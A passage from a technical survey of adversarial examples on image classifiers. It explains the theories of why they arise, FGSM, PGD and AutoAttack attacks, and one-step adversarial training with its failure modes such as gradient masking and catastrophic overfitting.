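*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is enough to reverse the sign of such a network's output. The network's weights are random, not learned, so overfitting cannot be the cause. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is too narrow compared with the widest.

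The proof has two parts. With weights scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer, and an input $x$ of length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of components, the output $f(x)$ is at most about a constant and the length of its gradient is at least a constant. Bartlett and colleagues then show that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around $x$. The network is therefore almost linear there, and a step of roughly constant length along the gradient carries the output through zero. Relative to the input, the size of that step is bounded by

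$$\frac{\|\eta\|_2}{\|x\|_2} \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant $c$ grows with depth, so the formula gives a rate rather than a usable number. The step follows the gradient itself, but for a gradient that points in a random direction, a signed step has to be only about 25% longer to have the same effect.

This result also shows where Tanay and Griffin's objection applies. Their enlarged digits kept the same pattern, and the weights matched it, so the logit grew as fast as the attacker's shift. Random weights match no pattern, so the terms of the logit partly cancel, as they do for random noise, and the logit grows only with $\sqrt{d}$ while the aligned shift grows with $d$. Extra dimensions therefore help the attacker to the extent that the classifier's weights are unrelated to the image's content.

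Near-linearity has limits even in random networks. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so changing the input barely affects the output. They leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space. Read strictly, the linear explanation requires an image and its FGSM version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in the networks tested they did not, and that the FGSM direction crossed more regions than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption, but that goes too far, because neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope. Bartlett and colleagues' proof allows the gradient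 to change abruptly as long as the change is small compared with the gradient itself.

### Patterns that predict the class but that people don't see

So far the perturbation has been a way to exploit a flaw in the model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often adds genuine evidence for the wrong class, of a kind that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

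$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\eta}\; y f(x+\eta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such a feature as readily as it uses ears or a tail.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" separates the effect of the perturbation from that of the visible picture. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

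In one version they chose the new class at random, so the visible content did not predict the label. In another they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. A network that learned the visible shapes would then call a real dog a cat and fail the test. The new networks still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and added a control with perturbations built not to fool other networks of the same design.

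| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues, restricted ImageNet | Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Crawford and colleagues, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% | not applicable |
| Altered, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Altered, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The fixed-rule result is more convincing. With random labels, the alterations can add a little visible evidence for the new class, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, but under the fixed rule, a network that relied on visible evidence would choose the wrong class. The control matters just as much because it showed that a new network learned nothing useful from perturbations peculiar to another network.

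In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network resisted attacks even though its training included no adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues replicated this benefit, but it was limited. With perturbations of up to 3/255, the network's accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a standard network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%.

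### Errors peculiar to one network

Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that do not work through predictive features, which Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out. To estimate how common these bugs are, they trained four more networks for each attacked network, with the same design but different random starts. They then compared how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output with the usual difference in that output between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the output about as much as a real change of class does, and a score near 0 means that it has almost no effect.

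The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.1 when a targeted PGD attack was run on CIFAR-10 networks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method of training a network so that its loss stays low when its parameters shift slightly.

| $\epsilon$ | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
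| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel, almost every successful attack on a standard network changed features that the other networks also responded to. Attacks that exploited bugs, meaning quirks of the one network, were the majority only when the limit was very small. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) removed many of these bugs but left the features just as easy to manipulate. The average change needed to manipulate them was 0.013 with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

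Bugs, which are adversarial images built not to fool other networks, are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to bugs and to ordinary adversarial images. The ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's class 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the bugs went back to their original class.

The score counts anything the retrained networks share as a feature of the data, but networks with the same design and training data could also share a flaw.

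### Interference between stored features

Work on superposition describes such a shared flaw. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions in a layer, so it cannot give each one a direction at right angles to all the others. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, of length one, and strength $a_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

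Interference is the sum of the contributions that other features make to a target feature because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the sign of each so that its contribution raises the target. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1 and the attacker activates each by 0.1, the target rises by 1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

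Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input was a list of numbers divided into blocks, one per class. The correct class was the one whose block had the largest total, so they could recompute it after any perturbation. A small linear network had to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes.

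The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the ones predicted from the network's geometry, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This match is weaker evidence for the geometric explanation than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the gap between two logits, which a gradient attack should find whatever the reason for the weakness. A better test is to remove the squeeze by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. In that setting, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any limit tested, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

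The geometry also determined whether an attack on one network worked on another. When the input numbers were independent, networks from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlated pairs of inputs raised the transfer rate to 33%, and correlations that linked all the classes raised it to 98%.

The results are less clear for real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the logits. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how each perturbation would affect the classes not involved in the attack, then compared the predictions with the actual effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, and attacks still succeeded with ten. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier,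 with 58.7% accuracy on clean images compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. They therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of the network. That result fits their theory, but it also fits Ilyas and colleagues' theory, because a network that no longer uses brittle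 features has fewer features to store.

### Telling the accounts apart

The random-network theorems show that near-linearity can be enough to produce adversarial examples without any training data, so neither predictive features nor overfitting is necessary. The relabelling experiment rules out pure overfitting as the main cause in trained networks, because a new network could not learn to recognise real images from perturbations that reflected only another network's overfitting. The experiment is consistent with the linear explanation, because a linear model's perturbation consists of the signs of its weights, and another model can learn from that perturbation if the weights reflect real differences between classes.

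Predictive features and superposition are harder to separate as explanations. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how a network stores what it has learned, so the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another. There is evidence for both views, since robustness changed when the data changed but the network didn't and, in the artificial setting, when the number of dimensions changed but the task didn't. Both causes could well operate in the same network. Transfer between retrained networks cannot show how much each contributes, because shared features and shared interference would both produce it. A decisive test would vary superposition in a full-sized image network while leaving its data and accuracy unchanged, which none of these studies did.

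### Whether a person could recognise the cause

These differences matter to an investigator who wants to know what in the image caused the error. On the linear explanation, no single part of the image did. Each pixel in the 784-pixel example supplied about 0.13% of the shift, so the ten most important pixels would account for only about 1.3%. If the model is simple, the perturbation may still be interpretable as a whole. Tanay and Griffin noticed that the weights of linear digit classifiers look like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted, and that the perturbations are plainly visible, whereas perturbations of GoogLeNet look like noise.

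If the decision changes because training tilted the boundary, the perturbation follows a direction in which real images scarcely vary, and there may be no difference between the classes for anyone to name. A non-robust feature is a better reason for the model's decision because it does predict the class, but a person can't check it by looking. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

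Under superposition, a perturbation may change features that are each familiar but make no sense in combination. When Stevinson and colleagues made a network classify a truck as a car, the perturbation also pushed the network away from "horse" and towards "ship". These shifts come from the angles between the class directions rather than from anything about the truck. An investigator can measure those angles only with access to the model.

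A readable explanation can therefore be misleading. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) trained a system to describe birds by visible attributes, using the image features of a network under attack. For a clean photograph of a painted bunting, it gave "red belly" and "blue head". For the altered photograph, which it classified as a herring gull, it gave "white belly" and "white head", although the bird's belly was still red. This description came from the same corrupted features as the wrong label, so it showed what those features now resembled but not what had changed them. Gulshad and colleagues nevertheless present such attributes as an intuitive account of why the classification changed.

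## Repeated signed steps, and what one-step tests and training miss

The gradient signs that FGSM computes at the original image stay correct along the whole step for a linear model, but they can change along the way in a deep network. Attackers therefore take several short signed steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### When the gradient turns

The earlier example of overshooting followed the loss along one straight line. The gradient can also turn sideways, because moving one component can reverse the best direction for another. Suppose an image has only two components, the limit is 0.1, and the loss near the image changes by

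$$\Delta J = 3\eta_1 + \eta_2 - 40\,\eta_1\eta_2$$

At the original image the gradient is (3, 1), so FGSM adds 0.1 to both components. The straight-line approximation predicts a gain of 0.4. The actual gain is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.4, or zero. Either change alone would raise the loss, but together they leave it unchanged.

If the attack takes steps of 0.02 instead, the first two bring both components to 0.04. There, the derivative for the second component is 1 − 40 × 0.04 = −0.6, so the third step lowers the second component while still raising the first. After nine steps the attack reaches (0.1, −0.1), where the gain is 0.6, the largest possible within the limit.

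Real networks behave like this too. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found adversarial perturbations whose dot product with the gradient at the original image was negative. On balance, these perturbations pointed against the direction FGSM takes. Successful perturbations also matched the original gradient less closely as the limit on perturbation size grew.

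### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the simplest repeated version of FGSM, which they called the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, $x^{(0)} = x$, and repeats

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Clipping keeps every component within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid pixel range. With a limit of 8 grey levels, a pixel that started at 120 and has risen to 128 stays there while its gradient is positive, but can move back down if the gradient turns negative.

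Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 10 steps for a limit of 8 and 20 for a limit of 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to let a pixel reach the edge of its permitted range without making the experiments too slow.

PGD is almost the same algorithm with a different starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran it as follows:

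1. Add a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each component of the image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Add $\alpha$ times the sign of the gradient.
4. Project the result back into the permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If there is time, start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Projection means moving to the nearest permitted point. When the limit is on the max norm, this is just the clipping of the basic iterative method. When it is on the Euclidean norm, projection shortens any perturbation that is too long. PGD with a max-norm limit therefore differs from the basic iterative method only in its random starts. (Some later attacks add momentum, which averages gradients over several steps, mainly to help the examples transfer.)

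Very large steps cause overshooting again, while too many small ones waste computation. The step size times the number of steps also has to exceed $\epsilon$, because a component may start on the wrong side of its range or reverse on the way. For MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 grey levels, they used steps of 2 levels, taking 7 of them during training and 20 in their hardest test. Each step takes about as much computation as one FGSM attack, so 100 steps from each of 20 starting points take about 2,000 times as much.

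Mądry and colleagues also used random starts to explore the loss around an image, running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as two points picked at random from the permitted box, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there could be isolated higher peaks in the loss that random starts rarely reach.

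### What AutoAttack adds

PGD still leaves several choices to whoever runs the test: the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. A poor choice makes a model look robust, and developers testing their own defence have little reason to look for a better one. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, list its four components:

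- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself during the attack.
- **APGD-DLR** does the same with another loss, which divides the gap between the correct logit and the best wrong one by a gap between other high-ranking logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so a very confident network cannot shrink its gradient to nothing.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
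- **Square Attack** changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so a misleading gradient cannot stop it.

The model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four attacks. The fixed settings make results from different laboratories easier to compare. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack for its rankings.

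You and Lee's measurements show why testing with a variety of attacks matters. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against ten-step PGD and then attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 53.0% under ten-step PGD, 51.8% under fifty-step PGD from each of ten random starts, and 48.3% under AutoAttack. Using fifty times as many PGD steps lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and switching to AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.5. Withstanding PGD on the training loss is therefore not enough, although this result does not refute Mądry's conjecture, which concerned gradients of that loss. Even an AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it.

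### One step and many steps on the same model

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared the two attacks on an ordinary Inception v3 network, an image classifier from Google, with a limit of 16 grey levels. The basic iterative method made the network's first choice wrong on 78% of 1,000 ImageNet images, only moderately more than FGSM's 65%. The difference was larger for the network's five best guesses, which missed the correct class for 46% of the FGSM images and 76% of the iterated ones. Many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are closely related, so a one-step attack often replaces one breed of dog with another.

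Raising the limit also does little to strengthen one-step attacks over much of its range. In their study of physical images, Kurakin and colleagues tested limits from 2 to 128 grey levels on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest limits, but accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a limit of 32. It fell again at higher limits, where the noise was also making the pictures unrecognisable to people. The iterated attacks lowered accuracy further, using finer perturbations that left the pictures recognisable.

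Networks trained to resist attacks show the difference more clearly. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network misclassified 4.4% of digits under FGSM and 10.7% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have missed more than half of the errors. Their robust CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43.9% of images under FGSM and 54.2% under 20-step PGD.

Recent models are no better protected unless they are trained to resist these attacks. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in You and Lee's work classified 94.6% of clean images correctly, but none after ten steps of PGD had altered them.

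Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared the two attacks on YOLOv8, a network that finds and labels objects in a picture. They trained it on 2,414 annotated images from a small robot car's camera, 70% for training and the rest for testing, and gave the attacker gradient access. With a limit of 0.04 they obtained these results:

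| Attack | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of real objects detected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.22 | 0.15 |

FGSM reduced the detector's recall by about a third and PGD by almost four-fifths. At half that limit, FGSM mostly made the detector lose objects in the background, while PGD also made it mistake stop signs and traffic lights for vehicles. The experiment used a small detector and a toy track, and Al Islam and El-Wakeel equate 0.04 with 8/255 although it is closer to 10/255. Neither point affects the comparison between the attacks, because both ran with the same limits on the same model.

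### Training on adversarial examples

FGSM was cheap enough to use during training, which was one of its original purposes. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an equal mixture of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tilde J(\theta, x, y) = \tfrac12 J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12 J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),\; y\big)$$

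The software computes the perturbation afresh each time, so the examples always target the current parameters.

The effect is easiest to see in a model with two classes, labelled $y = \pm1$, and a logit $w \cdot x + b$. Training on the worst perturbation of every image then minimises the average of

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\epsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i| \;-\; y\,(w\cdot x + b)\big)\Big)$$

For the 784-pixel model with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first term in the exponent is 3.92, exactly the amount by which FGSM shifted the logit. Training therefore computes the loss as if every image's logit were 3.92 closer to the wrong side. The model can lower the loss by classifying images more decisively or by shrinking weights that contribute little. Once an image is far enough on the right side, the extra term hardly affects the loss. An ordinary penalty on the absolute size of the weights does not fade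 in this way, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a very small one left a maxout network stuck with an error above 5% on its training data.

In their main result, adversarial training cut the error of a maxout network on MNIST FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.25$ from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean digits also fell slightly, to an average of 0.78% for a larger version of the network. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes on FGSM examples was still 81.4%.

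Mądry and colleagues later gave adversarial training a more general form:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\eta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, while the developer tries to solve the outer minimization. If a model's loss on this combined problem were close to zero, no permitted perturbation could fool it on typical images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. The software builds an adversarial example for each image in a batch, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those examples. A theorem by John Danskin justifies this method when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the method steadily lowered the adversarial loss in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

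Success also required large networks. When they trained small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every digit, even though ordinary training taught networks of the same size to classify accurately. (Networks that do learn from adversarial training also tend to have input gradients that people find easier to read.)

The substitution is harmless only if the attack comes close to the maximum. FGSM may come close at the start of training, but training changes the loss surface that FGSM depends on.

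### Reading the label from the perturbation

A model trained on FGSM examples can do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues found this when they scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet. Their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of FGSM images in which each pixel value was changed by at most 8 grey levels.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. The formula for FGSM contains the true label, and one signed step is a simple, predictable change. The network can learn to recognise the pattern the formula produces for each class and infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, probably because the results were more varied. They therefore advised against testing robustness with FGSM built on true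 labels and recommended using the model's own predicted label instead.

They also re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014. At the setting where the leak was worst, 79 of the network's correct answers on 10,000 digits were due to the attack's use of the true label. The adversarial examples caused far more than 79 errors, which explains why nobody had noticed the leak.

Leaked labels may not fully explain the rise in accuracy. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in networks whose training examples did not depend on the true label. It attributes the rise to the shape of the loss, because over a range of small perturbation limits, a step along the clean image's gradient direction lowered the trained network's loss. In that case the network would not need to recognise anything, since the attack would be making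 the image easier to classify correctly.

Training without the true label did not solve the larger problem either. For their main ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the share of images classified correctly with pixel changes limited to 8 grey levels.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
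|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the network's weakness to the one-step attack, but it didn't help against the attacks that take repeated steps. The basic iterative method did slightly more damage to the adversarially trained network than to the ordinary one.

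### How one-step training masks the gradient

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the failure. A network trained on FGSM examples needs only a low loss at the FGSM point, and there are two ways to get one. The network can become robust, so that no perturbation within the limit produces a high loss. Or the loss can bend sharply near the image, so that FGSM lands somewhere harmless while worse points remain nearby:

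$$J(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x+\eta, y)$$

Training is equally satisfied with either outcome, because it measures only the left-hand side.

The curve used earlier, $\Delta J(s) = as - \tfrac12 hs^2$, shows how large an increase in loss the second outcome can hide. If the curvature $h$ equals $2a/\epsilon$, the loss at the full step equals the starting loss, whatever the slope $a$. Halfway along, it is higher by $a\epsilon/4$. This peak rises with the slope, but FGSM misses it because it takes the full step at once.

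Tramèr and colleagues looked for this in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On 1,000 test images, the loss reached by the one-step attack was 19% of the loss reached by an iterated attack for an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% for the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterated perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the two attacks went in almost unrelated directions. The average length of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17. In this kind of gradient masking, the gradient is large and calculated correctly, unlike the vanishing gradients of the ballot classifiers, but it describes the loss only very close to the image.

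Examples built on other networks exposed the problem. With a limit of 16/256, the adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6% on one-step examples built on itself and 36.3% on those built on Inception v4, an ordinary network with a different design. An attacker with gradient access can also use examples built on other networks, so a direct attack that causes fewer errors than those examples has not benefited from that access. The 2014 results show a similar but smaller gap. The adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 17.9% of the examples built on it and 19.6% of those built on the original network.

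The attack also produced weaker images in general when it was run on the adversarially trained network. One-step examples built on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those built on the ordinary version. Inception v4 had not been trained on such images, so adversarial training had done more than teach Inception v3 to recognise a particular kind of perturbation.

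Tramèr and colleagues tackled this problem by training a network on examples built on several other networks whose parameters stayed fixed, so the network in training could not weaken the examples by distorting its own loss. A model trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which attackers could not see the models. Mądry and colleagues objected that PGD still reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks when the attacker has access to their gradients, so the method helped against transferred attacks but did not solve direct ones.

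### Catastrophic overfitting

The same failure can appear suddenly during one-step training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) describes this as catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to strong attacks falls to nearly zero while accuracy on clean images stays high. The paper traces the concept to a 2020 paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter. A developer who monitors only accuracy on FGSM examples will see no warning, and may even see that accuracy improve.

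Tramèr and colleagues' analysis suggests how training on FGSM examples can fail. Early in training, the loss is close to linear within the perturbation limit, so FGSM examples are nearly as harmful as PGD examples and learning from them helps against both. At some point an update makes the loss curve enough around some images that FGSM overshoots. The FGSM examples for those images become easy to classify and the training loss falls, which favours further updates of the same kind. Training no longer includes the examples that would have corrected the fault.

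The risk grows with the perturbation limit, because a straight line approximates the loss less well over a longer distance. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM was a reasonable substitute for PGD in training when $\epsilon$ was small, but at large $\epsilon$ it produced networks with poor accuracy on clean images and no robustness to PGD. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports label leaking and gradient masking on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers when the limit was 12 or 16 grey levels. For ImageNet, where the limit was 16, it uses two steps of 8 levels instead of one of 16.

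Most remedies keep the single step but are meant to prevent the loss from bending. Wong and colleagues' FGSM-RS uses the random start from PGD. The attack then measures the gradient at a point that varies randomly, so a bend right next to the clean image does less to weaken it. N-FGSM draws the starting point from a wider range than the perturbation limit allows.

Random starts reduce the problem but don't remove it. FGSM-RS is still highly prone to catastrophic overfitting, according to You and Lee, and Pan and Yao found that its results on CIFAR-10 varied widely between runs.

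Gradient alignment, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, targets the bending itself. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x J(\theta, x+u, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $u$ is a random perturbation within the limit and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and falls as they diverge. If the gradient keeps its direction throughout the permitted range, the signs that FGSM reads at the start stay valid. The drawback is cost, because training has to differentiate an expression that already contains gradients.

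You and Lee instead limit how far the logits can move. If $f(x)$ is the list of logits and $f(x')$ the list for the adversarial example, the cross-entropy loss satisfies

$$J(f(x')) \le J(f(x)) + \big(f(x')-f(x)\big)\cdot\nabla_f J(f(x)) + \tfrac14\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2^2$$

They train on the right-hand side, which penalises large changes in the logits even when they happen to be harmless. On CIFAR-10 this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.8% to 47.3% for gradient alignment and from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM. For FGSM-RS it lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5%, and You and Lee suggest this is because smoothing the loss around poorly chosen examples does more harm than good. Accuracy also rose for many-step training, from 48.3% to 49.9%, so the new loss did not close the gap between one-step and many-step training.

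### One-step training in 2026

Developers of these remedies used different networks, training schedules and extra data, which made their claims hard to compare. A benchmark that Pan and Yao published in April 2026 tests more than twenty methods under the same conditions. They trained networks with each method for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, using three random seeds and no additional images. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). All the networks were variants of the 18-layer ResNet.

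The table shows five of the methods. LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training. The many-step row is PGD training with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the parameters as the final model.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS (random start) | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
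| CIFAR-10 | Gradient alignment | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, many steps | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 39.5% | 16.6% | 35 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-RS (random start) | 49.0% | 21.4% | 34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gradient alignment | 54.6% | 25.4% | 94 |
| CIFAR-100 | LIET | 50.5% | 26.6% | 39 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, many steps | 57.6% | 26.9% | 117 |
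| Tiny ImageNet | FGSM | 40.0% | 14.9% | 135 |
| Tiny ImageNet | FGSM-RS (random start) | 43.9% | 16.3% | 135 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gradient alignment | 45.4% | 17.9% | 599 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LIET | 44.8% | 19.9% | 191 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD, many steps | 48.1% | 19.8% | 476 |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step training can match or exceed many-step training with much less computation. The claim that it can match is fair for robustness, since LIET came within about half a percentage point of PGD training on every dataset and took 33% to 40% of the time. It is harder to support the claim that one-step training can do better. LIET's lead on Tiny ImageNet was 0.11 points, which is less than the variation between runs, and PGD training was ahead on both CIFAR datasets. PGD training also had higher clean accuracy on all three datasets, by 7 points on CIFAR-100. One-step methods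 clearly beat PGD training without weight averaging, but that comparison is uneven because Pan and Yao used weight averaging for the one-step methods.

Pan and Yao also helped to develop LIET and wrote the code for every method in the benchmark, but independent results support the same conclusion. In You and Lee's experiments, FGSM-PGI, a one-step method that starts from perturbations saved earlier in training, reached 48.4% accuracy against AutoAttack in 0.89 hours. Ten-step PGD training reached 48.3% in 2.34 hours.

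Plain FGSM training did badly in the benchmark but did not collapse to zero, probably because of how Pan and Yao chose the final models. They kept the version of each network that scored highest against ten-step PGD on held-out images. If a network collapsed halfway through training, they would have kept a version from before the collapse. The results for one-step training therefore depend on using a many-step test to decide when to stop.

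Even fifty-step PGD can overstate a model's robustness. ELLE, a one-step training method that encourages the loss to stay locally linear, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. The spread under fifty-step PGD suggests that the failed run scored about 37% on that test, so PGD would have missed almost the whole collapse. Another method, SSAT, scored 51.5% under fifty-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack.

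### What a passed FGSM test is worth

An FGSM test can prove that a model is vulnerable by producing an image that fools it, but a passed test shows only that, for most images, the one perturbation FGSM tries within the permitted range is harmless. One-step training can make that perturbation harmless without protecting the model against any of the others, so the test is least informative for models that were trained with FGSM as a defense. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) calls models that gain only this limited protection pseudo-robust.

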